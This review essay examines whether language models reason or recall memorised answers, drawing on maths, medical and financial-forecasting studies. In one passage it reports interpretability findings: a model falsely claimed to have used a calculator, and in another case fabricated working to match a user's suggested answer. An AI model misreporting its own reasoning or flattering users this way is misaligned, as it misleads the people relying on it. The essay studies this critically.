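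Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, ran a related test on 13 models. They gave each model a school mathematics problem from GSM8K with the beginning of a solution, which sometimes included a false calculation, and asked it to finish the solution. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more, and gives half of them away. The altered solution contained the false calculation 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of the correct 28.

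Small models suffered most. An arithmetic error cut the accuracy of Ministral 3B from 80% to 22%, and that of GPT-4o mini from 98% to 73%. GPT-5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not misled at all, scoring 98% without the errors and 99% with them. (There were 100 problems for each kind of error, so a difference of one point means nothing.)

For the small models, the written steps determined the answer, even when the steps were wrong. The larger models' results are encouraging for accuracy but harder to interpret. The output of Google's Gemini 3 Flash labeled one of the false calculations a typo and corrected it, which looks like real checking. A model could also get past an error by recalling the answer, since GSM8K has been public for years. In either case, the model is not simply following the written steps, so they are a weaker guide to how it reached its answer.

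### What studies of model internals add

Researchers with access to a model's internal states, the numbers it calculates as it processes each token, can look for the computation itself. Brauer and colleagues did this for the fillers, using questions such as "What is the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon?" They found the first number in the states for the early dots, the second a little later, and the sum just before the answer.

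When the model got a sum wrong, its internal states usually still contained the two atomic numbers but not the total. The model had recalled both facts but failed to add them, which nobody could have known from the row of dots and the wrong answer it wrote. When another language model helped interpret the states, the method recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases. However, these tasks had clear intermediate values, and most real questions don't.

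*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might recall a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers built a second model that approximates the first but is easier to interpret. It contains 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. They mapped how the features influenced one another, then tested the map on the original model. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It would not have done so if it had relied entirely on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

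"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, alongside the route through Texas. The model therefore seems to have used both genuine reasoning and a shortcut to reach the same answer. This is a good reason to treat recall as a matter of degree, and it makes it hard to label each answer as one or the other.

The same paper compares the model's written reasoning with its internal computation. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the map showed that it used the square root of 64, which matched what it wrote. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

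In a third example, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model changed its working to match. A reader would have seen a calculation that seemed to confirm the user's own answer, which makes this kind of error especially persuasive.

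Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. They also note that the second model only approximates the first, and that the map does not explain why the model paid attention to one part of the text over another. In the cosine examples, the researchers also had a clear idea of what they might find, which someone checking an unfamiliar medical answer would not have.

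### Separating memory from general methods

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) examines a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The method uses the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If a small change to the weights in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the loss has high curvature in that direction.

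A memorised passage tends to have high curvature in some direction, because the model reproduces it exactly only if certain weights have precise values. This direction differs between passages, so averaging over a large amount of text mostly removes the individual peaks, and directions that matter to many texts stand out. The researchers could therefore sort parts of the weights by average curvature and remove those with the lowest, which should contain much of the memorised material.

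Researchers tested this edit on OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data are public. The model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit, and only 3.4% afterwards. Its scores after the edit were 95–106% of the original on tests of logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions supplied with the relevant text. They fell to 74–86% of the original on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and to 66–74% on mathematics with a lot of arithmetic.

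The loss of arithmetic is the surprising result. In one problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote the same working as the original, including the final sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised common sums, or it may do arithmetic using specialised weights that the edit happened to remove. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

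Their result supports the idea that recall and general reasoning depend on partly different weights. It can't be used to test an individual answer, because the curvature is an average over many texts and the scores describe whole groups of questions. The answer to a particular logic question might still be memorised, even if the model continues to do well on logic questions as a group after the edit. Lindsey and colleagues' method can examine a single answer, but only partially and only when it works.

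Both methods also need the model's weights or internal states, which users of commercial models don't have. Those users may not even have the trace, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI released the reasoning behind its May 2026 proof as a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. That is a sensible way to explain a proof to mathematicians, who can check it themselves, but the summary is even further than the raw trace from the process that produced the proof.

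### How explanations affect readers

Most people have to judge an answer from the text alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) measured how well people do this by showing them language models' answers with explanations and asking how likely each answer was to be correct. The test included multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer.

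People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they would have been had they seen the model's internal probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The maze experiments suggest that the length of a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of effort, though length is sometimes reasonable evidence in a person's work. On loop-free mazes like those it was trained on, the model wrote longer traces when the search was harder, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly). On mazes with loops, the correlation was 0.02. Trace length stopped reflecting difficulty when the problem was unfamiliar, which is when a reader would most want a warning.

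In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell explains people's trust by saying that we naturally respond to language as if a person had produced it. A colleague who sets out a clear argument has usually followed something like it, or could at least defend it. Readers may expect the same of a model without noticing.

Explanations can help if they contain the right information. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded explanations to express more doubt where the model's own confidence was low, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's internal confidence is informative. A model that strongly remembers the original cowboy riddle might well be confident about the horse even when the riddle has been altered.

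In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) found that explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. But participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

The finding about contradictions shows that people read explanations critically, but this offers less protection against recalled reasoning, which is often consistent. In the ants puzzle, a reader would find the error only by going back to the question. Sources have a similar weakness, because a source for the original puzzle would confirm the answer of 3/4. Neither experiment tested explanations of this kind, so it is unknown how often readers notice the errors in them.

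### Do models overrate themselves on familiar tasks?

Readers who can't judge an answer from its text might ask the model whether it can do the task. Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue in *Mirage of Mastery* that memorisation makes the model's reply to that question unreliable too. They compare a model to a medical student who has memorised old cases and feels confident about diagnosing new ones, but struggles when a case changes slightly.

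They asked each of four models to invent tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that it found difficult but could just manage. In a separate step, the model had to confirm that it could do the task. The researchers then changed each confirmed task in three stages:

- Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced technical terms with related ones and adjusted the data and formulas to fit.
- Google Translate put the instructions into German, French or Spanish, leaving the data in English.
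- A program changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered any lists whose order did not matter.

The original model then had to solve the altered task or declare it infeasible. Each of the four fields had 34 tasks, and each task had three altered versions, giving 408 altered tasks per model.

The MIRAGE score is the average share of altered versions that the model declares infeasible. With m original tasks and n altered versions of each:

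MIRAGE = (1/m) × Σᵢ (rejected versions of task i ÷ n)

If a model rejects two of the three versions of one task and one of the three versions of another, its score is (2/3 + 1/3) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A score of 0 means it kept its original verdict every time.

GPT-4o scored 0.79, meaning that it rejected about four in five altered versions of tasks it had invented and said it could do. DeepSeek-V3 also scored 0.79, Mistral Large scored 0.58, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.46. The highest score in any field was Mistral's 0.96 in science. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had drawn their original confidence from memorised problems and solutions. Kale (2026) repeats this conclusion in *Mirage of Mastery*, the later conference version, and warns of serious risks in healthcare, law and research.

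The scores don't establish the cause. The instructions asked for tasks at the edge of the model's ability, "just the right side of your feasibility boundary". A small increase in difficulty could make such a task infeasible, and reading instructions in one language and data in another might add that much difficulty.

The model also answered different questions before and after the changes. The prompt used to confirm the original tasks called each one "a simple task" and asked for a single word, feasible or infeasible. The later prompt reminded the model that it had boundaries and asked for a solution as well. A model could easily answer "feasible" to the first prompt and "infeasible" to the second even if the task stayed the same.

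The paper doesn't describe the obvious control, which is to give the models the unaltered tasks with the later prompt. If GPT-4o rejected 40% of the tasks in that control, the alterations would account for only about half of its score of 0.79, and memorisation would account for an unknown part of that half.

Some altered tasks may really have been infeasible. Another language model rewrote them, sometimes adding data and changing formulas, and then a program changed all the numbers. For instance, if a task includes three probabilities that add up to 1, raising each by 15% makes the task nonsensical. Kale and Nadadur checked 10% of the samples by hand while refining the process. A model is right to reject a broken task, but the rejection still raises the MIRAGE score.

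Their second measure, SKEW, also has a problem. It compares the verdicts on the original task and its three altered versions, and gives the fraction of the six possible pairs that differ. If a model rejects all three versions, three of the six pairs differ, so SKEW is 0.5. By these formulas, SKEW can never be less than half of MIRAGE. Mistral's MIRAGE score of 0.96 in science therefore requires a SKEW of at least 0.48, but the paper reports 0.34. Either at least one of those figures is wrong, or the researchers calculated them differently from the formulas they give.

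Most importantly, the experiment doesn't measure whether the models could do the tasks. To show that a model overrates itself on familiar material, researchers would need to mark its solutions to the original tasks and find that many were wrong. If its solutions to both versions were mostly right, a high MIRAGE score would mean that the model had underrated itself on the altered ones. Researchers would also need evidence that the original tasks were familiar, since the models invented them for the experiment. They could look for that evidence by using a model whose training data are public, such as OLMo.

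Kale and Nadadur's explanation could still be correct, and it fits the riddle results, in which better memory of a riddle went with worse performance on its altered version. Whatever the cause, the instability matters to users. If a model's answer about whether it can do a task changes when the task is translated and given new numbers, that answer is not a dependable estimate of its ability. Testing the model on similar cases is more reliable than accepting its claim that it can handle one.

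## Medical questions with the expected answer removed

Language models score close to 100% on MedQA, a standard collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Because the questions are public, a model could reach that score through medical reasoning, memory or both. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They kept the patient's story the same but replaced the correct option, which a model might remember, with "None of the other answers".

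In the paper's example, the correct option was "Reassurance", meaning that the doctor should explain that there is no cause for alarm. The altered version replaces that option with "None of the other answers". The right decision about the patient is the same, but a model can no longer answer correctly by picking the phrase that usually goes with such a case.

The study began with 100 questions. A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, and 68 questions were included in the test. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both versions in March and April 2025.

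| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% (63 of 68) | 83.82% (57) | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% (65) | 79.41% (54) | 16.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% (60) | 61.76% (42) | 26.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% (63) | 58.82% (40) | 33.82 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% (58) | 48.53% (33) | 36.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% (55) | 42.65% (29) | 38.24 |

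(The paper's running text attaches the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to the wrong models. The counts in its table add up, so the figures here come from the table.)

Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical problem is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons about the patient should do equally well on both, while one that has learned to connect certain stories with certain answers should do worse when the expected answer is missing. All six models did worse, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, declined the least. The researchers conclude that the models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that for now they should only be used to support clinicians, with clinicians overseeing them.

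### Why the new option is hard for anyone

The altered question requires more than the original. On most exam questions, a model can succeed by choosing the option that looks best, even if it is unsure about all of them. Once the correct option is removed, the model has to decide that every remaining option is wrong.

Suppose a model has never seen the questions and correctly rejects each of the four remaining wrong options 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it rejects all four 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, which is about what o3-mini scored. If it rejects each wrong option 90% of the time, it gets 66%, slightly above Claude's score. So models could get roughly the scores in the upper half of the table without any recall. Llama's 43% is harder to explain this way, because Llama would have to accept each wrong option about one time in five.

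Physicians would face the same extra difficulty and might also have lost ten or twenty points. Bedi and colleagues did not test any physicians, which is a serious gap.

The 32 questions left out of the test suggest that the second-best option is often defensible once the best one is removed, and some of the 68 in the test may be borderline as well.

Models may also have learned in training that the right answer to an exam question is nearly always one of the named options. This habit would lower their scores even on questions that weren't in their training data. It is a weakness in exams, but it may matter less in a clinic, where the model has no list of options to choose from.

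Finally, the numbers are small. DeepSeek-R1's whole drop is six questions, and the published margin of error runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. (Even that margin is a bit doubtful. The end points of all six published intervals are multiples of 1/74, not 1/68, so they seem to belong to a slightly different set of questions.)

### The same change on private questions

A better test for recall would make the same substitution in questions that models can't have seen. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) reports such a test of 16 models, using general exam questions rather than medical ones. The public questions came from MMLU and the private ones from a set called UNED-Access.

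Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, depending on the model. Several large and widely used models did worse than chance. Random guessing would sometimes select "None of the other answers", so a model that does worse must be biased toward the wrong options or against the new one.

The substitution lowered scores more on the public questions than on the private ones, as one would expect if the models had memorised some of the public answers. But it also lowered scores on the private questions, which memory of particular questions can't explain. The drops that Bedi and colleagues measured are therefore probably due to both recalled answers and difficulty ruling out options, and their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

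Sánchez Salido and colleagues also found much smaller drops in recent models trained for reasoning, which matches the order in the medical table. A model's parameter count did not reliably predict the size of its drop.

### Patients who break the pattern

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 new medical questions for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. Many describe a familiar case but include a fact that makes the usual answer wrong. They test for an error that psychologists call the Einstellung effect in humans, in which someone keeps using a method that has often worked before after it has stopped working.

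Bleeding in the brain is a well-known danger of drugs that prevent blood clots. One question describes a patient on such a drug who has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. GPT-4o still argued that there might be bleeding, citing an abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity. The right choice was to ask for more of the patient's history.

Another question concerns a blood pressure measurement on an amputated limb. Doctors often repeat a doubtful reading, and OpenAI's o1 chose to do so, claiming that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. No such cuffs exist. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace contains the same false claim. As in the starving lions example, a false fact supports the usual answer.

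The questions required only basic clinical knowledge, and at least two of three physicians had to agree that a new medical graduate could reasonably answer each one. Five physicians took the test and averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% each and o1 at 48%.

This study provides the human comparison that the answer-removal study lacked. The physicians scored higher than the language models, but not by much, given that the researchers designed the questions to make language models fail. The physicians had only two hours, or 72 seconds per question, and might have done better with more time.

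On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% and the physicians averaged 36%. The model's overall score was 52%, so it must have averaged about 52% on the other 80 questions, where the physicians scored 73%. Twenty questions is a small sample, but if the pattern is real, a physician's sense of which cases are easy is a poor guide to when the model needs checking.

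Asking the same question again wouldn't help much either. Kim and colleagues asked the models each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. Even the best models' answers agreed more often than they were correct.

Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet patients like these, so 52% is not an estimate of how often a model would be right in a hospital. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better, though perhaps only because the questions are now online.

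### Freshly written questions

Some of the same researchers have since built MedEvalArena, a test that anyone can regenerate when it becomes outdated (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026, *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Six leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote very difficult questions in the style of specialist medical exams and then judged them. A question was kept only if at least four models found it logically sound and at least four found it medically acceptable. Each model wrote questions until 50 of its own had been kept, and then all six answered all 300.

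The researchers compared the 300 questions with more than 200,000 public items, including MedQA, and found no copies or near-copies. Memory of the exact questions therefore does not explain the models' scores, which ranged from 85.7% (Kimi K2 Thinking) to 91.7% (Claude Opus 4.5).

Physicians answered a sample of 90 questions and got 85.6% right, compared with 94.4% for the models as a group. The difference could be due to chance, and the scoring favored the models because a question counted as correct if at least three of the six got it right. On the full exam, the models' individual scores averaged 88.2%.

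However, a new question can still be of a familiar kind. The models wrote these questions from the same medical literature they learned from, and nobody asked them to include a fact that cancels the usual answer. The judging may also have favoured questions the models could answer correctly. Four of the six models were 17 to 33 percentage points more likely to give a question top marks for medical accuracy if they had answered it correctly. If several models shared a mistaken belief, they could have voted out a good question that exposed it.

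Prem and colleagues had physicians check the 90 questions for faults. The physicians flagged 17 as possibly wrong or illogical, but another physician upheld the original answer each time. This is good evidence that the surviving questions were sound, but it doesn't show what the panel discarded.

MedEvalArena therefore supports a fairly strong claim about how recent models perform on new, ordinary questions. It doesn't show how they would do on unusual cases, such as the patient whose blood pressure nobody can take in the usual place.

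### MAI-DxO and the very hard cases

The most impressive medical results so far come from a test without answer options. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

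The hard cases come from a long-running series in the New England Journal of Medicine. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 of them into simulated consultations. The doctor or system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file has no result for a test, that model makes up a plausible one.

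MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks for consistency.

The arguing doctor addresses the weakness that Kim and colleagues found, and one case from the Science study suggests that the arrangement helps. The patient had scurvy, and had been falling and bruising for months, with weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) reports that GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test.

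Nori and colleagues accept that some models may have trained on the journal's published diagnoses, even though these are behind a paywall. They therefore set aside the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025. In a chart caption they describe these cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but in the main text they claim only that most of them appeared after the models' training cutoffs. MAI-DxO did about as well on these cases as on the 248 older ones, so the researchers conclude that memorisation does not explain its results.

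This is much better evidence than a benchmark score alone. But if the newer cases happened to be easier, a system could do equally well on both groups while still getting help from memory on the older ones. The physicians' results can't show whether the newer cases were easier, because in the 2025 study they attempted only the 56 new cases. Results from the models without the five-doctor arrangement could in principle show this, but those models may have memorised the same cases.

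The 2025 check may also not apply to the 83% figure. The Science study included GPT-5, which is newer than any model in the 2025 version. Newer models usually have later training cutoffs, which leave fewer of the 304 cases unseen.

Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, also did well on cases from this series. *"Thinking" AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*, an article on the website Lifespan.io, reports no significant difference in performance between cases from before and after the model's cutoff. This agrees with Microsoft's results, and the two separate checks make it unlikely that models are mainly reciting the published diagnoses.

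The comparison with physicians is weaker than the check for memory. All of Microsoft's physicians in the 2025 study were generalists, who would normally refer patients like these to a specialist. They also couldn't use a search engine, because they might have found the published case. They averaged 20%. The 36% in the later study is the fairer figure because physicians there had reference materials.

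### Which patients resemble exam cases

In an exam question, someone has already examined the patient, chosen the findings that matter and put them into medical language. The situation is fairly similar when a doctor takes a full history from an adult with a typical case of a common disease and types it into a model. MedQA and MedEvalArena scores are reasonable evidence of how well the model will handle such a case.

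Scores on ordinary medical exams are weaker evidence of how a model will advise a patient whose history changes the usual advice, such as someone with a stomach bypass. They are weaker still when important facts are missing. A person typing symptoms at home may not mention an old operation because they have no reason to think it matters, and the best reply is then a question. Kim and colleagues included an option to seek more information in 53 of their 100 questions, which ordinary exams seldom do.

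Models seem to be worse early in a case than at the end. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave 21 models information from 29 published cases in stages, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but every one failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of diseases a doctor should still be considering.

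Nori and colleagues point out that none of their 304 hard cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so they couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that isn't there. Suppose that one in 100 patients with some complaint is seriously ill, and that a system always identifies that patient but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about six people in every 100, five of them wrongly. A test that includes only ill patients can't measure these false alarms. Reassurance, the answer that Bedi and colleagues deleted from their example, is the right answer for many patients.

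### Evidence from real patients

Evidence from real patients is encouraging but limited. In the same research, o1-preview diagnosed 76 patients at a Boston emergency department from their records. Its triage diagnosis was exact or very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two experienced doctors, as Particle.news reports in *OpenAI’s Reasoning Model Outperforms Doctors on Text-Based Diagnoses, Science Study Finds*. Hospital records are not normally on the internet, so the model is very unlikely to have recalled these particular patients. However, it relied on notes that staff had already written and did not have to take a history from a frightened or confused patient.

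Recall is an even less plausible explanation when nobody knew the answer. OpenAI describes a study from June 2026 in which its o3 Deep Research model reviewed the cases of about 375 children whom specialists had been unable to diagnose. The model suggested explanations, and after expert review and further tests, physicians established a diagnosis in 18 cases (4.8%).

Neither study shows what happens when a doctor uses a model during a consultation. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) summarises two randomised trials that come closer. In one, access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone outperformed them by 16%. In the other, blinded specialists compared cardiologists' assessments of complex heart cases. They preferred the assessments made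 with an AI system's help 46.7% of the time and those made without it 32.7% of the time.

The first trial casts doubt on the standard advice, which Bedi and colleagues repeat, that a clinician should oversee the model. The physicians evidently ignored good suggestions, and a clinician who can't recognize good suggestions may also miss bad ones. Oversight will probably work better when it doesn't depend on reading the model's argument. In the study of unsolved cases, for example, a suggestion had to pass further tests before it could become a diagnosis.

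MAI-DxO does not yet have that kind of evidence. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the Science study was a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft plans to study the system in a hospital. That study would be most useful if it measured how often the system alarms healthy people and how often it misses facts that patients did not think to mention, since the 304 cases could not show either.

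## Financial forecasts by models that already know the outcome

Financial forecasts and their outcomes both have dates, so it is easier than in medicine to separate the cases a model could have read about from the ones it couldn't. But recall is also a bigger problem in finance, because people usually judge a forecasting method by testing it on past data.

This kind of trial is called a backtest. To backtest a method for picking shares, an analyst might choose a past date, such as March 2020, give the method only what investors knew then, record its choices, and compare them with what prices did next. Repeating this for many dates can produce years of results in an afternoon. The results mean little if the method has any information from after the date being tested, a fault called look-ahead bias.

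Look-ahead bias in a conventional program usually comes from a mistake in the data, such as using fourth-quarter figures to predict the third quarter. An analyst can find it by checking the dates. A language model can have the same bias even when its input data has no such mistake, because a model asked to forecast 2020 may have read about that year in training.

The bias can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasts. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of rating the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text from before the 2008 financial crisis might call the article optimistic, while one also trained on text about the crisis might call it negative.

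### How much a model remembers

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, for past values of economic and market statistics. In the simplest version, they gave it only the name of the statistic and the date. For the daily closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, its average error was 0.61% for dates before the cutoff and 16.87% for dates after it. For the monthly unemployment rate, the average error was 0.03 percentage points before the cutoff and 0.26 after.

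The model remembered large companies better than small ones. Over the last ten years before the cutoff, its average error was 3.2% for share prices in the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% in the smallest. It could also be very accurate for one famous company and not another, with average errors of 0.37% for Meta and 36% for Apple. (Nearly all the Apple errors were underestimates, possibly because the model remembered prices that data services had later adjusted for share splits.)

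This is strong evidence of memory, but it doesn't prove that the model uses that memory to forecast. A model could have memorized what the market did on some date and still base its forecast on a headline's content.

### Asking about Kodak without the news

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025; revised June 2026) tested for that connection. The study used Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with training data up to December 2023, to rate each of 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price.

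In a separate query, the researchers gave the model only the company's name, its ticker (the short code for its shares) and the date of the next trading day. They asked whether the price had gone up or down, and told the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recall. Instead of just taking the answer, they read off the probability that the model assigned to each of the three words. They define lookahead propensity, or LAP, as:

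LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means that the model commits to a direction, and a LAP near 0 means that it answers "unknown".

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose about 318% the next day. When the researchers asked about July 29 without supplying any news, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

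The headline in this example was "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". The model could have rated it as good without remembering anything, but a backtest would count the rating as a successful forecast either way.

LAP measures how readily the model gives a definite answer, not whether that answer is right, so the researchers also tested whether P(up) − P(down) predicted returns. An increase of 1 in this difference was associated with a 0.26% higher return. The effect was 0.31% in the half of the sample with higher LAP and undetectable in the other half.

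The model recalled the direction of some price moves, but many of its confident answers were probably guesses. If it had always recalled the direction correctly, the effect would have been about as large as an average daily price move, which was roughly 1% or more in this sample.

### What the product term shows

Gao and colleagues then estimated this equation, with further adjustments for each company and date:

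outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error

In this equation, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, changes the expected outcome by β₁ + β₃ × LAP. If the model uses only the headline, its forecasts should be no more accurate for dates whose outcomes it has memorized than for other dates, so β₃ should be zero. β₃ should be positive if memorized outcomes leak into the forecasts, because accuracy should then be highest where memorization is strongest.

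Without the LAP terms, each step in the forecast was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. With them, β₁ was 0.141 and β₃ was 0.162, so the effect of a step was 0.141% where LAP was 0 and 0.303% where LAP was 1. A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP (0.415) added 0.162 × 0.415 = 0.067 percentage points to the effect of each step, about a third of the 0.21% estimated without the LAP terms.

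The researchers ran a second test on companies' capital spending (money spent on things like buildings and equipment). The model read the first 1,000 words of an earnings call, in which managers discuss results with investors, and predicted whether the company would spend more or less. The researchers measured the outcome as capital spending two quarters later, as a percentage of the company's assets.

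In the table, the t-statistic is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty. Researchers usually treat a value above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Headlines and share returns | Earnings calls and capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Average LAP before the cutoff | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Effect of one step before the cutoff | 0.21 points | 0.55 points |
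| Extra effect per standard deviation of LAP | 0.067 points | 0.065 points |
| t-statistic of β₃ before the cutoff | 3.64 | 2.01 |
| t-statistic of β₃ after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |
| Effect of one step after the cutoff | 0.44 points | 0.23 points |

The capital-spending result is weaker. The extra effect is only 12% of the original effect, and the model's answers rarely indicated any recall, with a LAP below 0.2 in 96% of cases.

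In both tests, β₃ was no longer statistically significant after the cutoff, as one would expect if it had reflected recall. But the forecasts still predicted the outcomes. For headlines, the effect of each step was twice as large in 2024 as in the backtest, so the model has some real ability to interpret news. An investor who relied on this backtest would have underestimated how well the signal worked in 2024. (One year is a short period, and the capital-spending effect fell, although the researchers adjusted for industry instead of company in the later data.)

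### The test's assumptions

Gao and colleagues assume that an outcome is the sum of a predictable part, μ, and a surprise, ε. A contaminated forecast contains some of the surprise:

forecast = μ + γ × LAP × ε

The number γ measures how much remembered outcomes influence the model's forecasts, and the test is whether γ is above zero. The method requires LAP to be unrelated to both μ and ε, and the surprises to be equally variable at every level of LAP.

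Surprises probably weren't equally variable. LAP averaged 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic caused unusually large price movements. When prices move that much, a correct "good" would come with a larger return even if the model recalled nothing, which could make β₃ positive.

The comparison with later data is meant to rule out such explanations, but in 2024 LAP was close to zero and varied by only a few millionths between forecasts. With so little variation, any effect of LAP would have been hard to detect, whatever its cause. In the capital-spending data, P(up) − P(down) still predicted spending after the cutoff, with a t-statistic of 2.98. The model could not have remembered those outcomes, so the tiny differences in its answers must have reflected something else about the companies.

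The method also assumes that the relationship between forecast and outcome gets stronger, or at least no weaker, as LAP rises. If V stands for variance, the expected change in the outcome per unit of forecast is:

slope = (V(μ) + γ × LAP × V(ε)) ÷ (V(μ) + γ² × LAP² × V(ε))

Daily share returns are mostly unpredictable. If V(ε) is 100 times V(μ), the slope rises until γ × LAP reaches about 0.09 and then falls. Strong contamination could therefore produce a zero or negative β₃. Gao and colleagues state this assumption and suggest checking it by estimating the slope separately for different ranges of LAP.

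A positive β₃ is therefore reasonable evidence of recall if surprises were similar across the sample, but a β₃ of zero doesn't show that a backtest is free of recall. The test also applies to a whole set of forecasts, so it can't show whether the model recalled a particular one.

### Trading agents after the cutoff

Some systems make trading decisions rather than just rating headlines. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five of these trading agents, all using GPT-4o. They compared the agents' results on large US-listed companies in the second and third quarters of 2021, before the model's cutoff, with their results in the second half of 2024, after it.

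One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is return per unit of risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) ÷ standard deviation of returns

The agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% from the earlier period to the later one, and their total returns fell by 50% to 72%.

Li and colleagues sensibly chose two periods in which the market rose by similar amounts, 13.8% and 13.4%, but the periods could still have differed in other ways, such as how much prices fluctuated or which companies did best. The agents' developers may also have tuned them to earlier markets, which would cause a similar fall in performance even if the model had not memorized any outcomes. Running a conventional trading program over the same two periods would have helped separate these explanations.

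The same paper includes an altered-problem test in which the researchers changed or removed company news, replaced past prices with averages or random movements, and altered other financial indicators. The agents kept between 69% and 82% of their predictions. Recall would produce this result, but an agent might also have good reason to keep a prediction when only some of its evidence changes.

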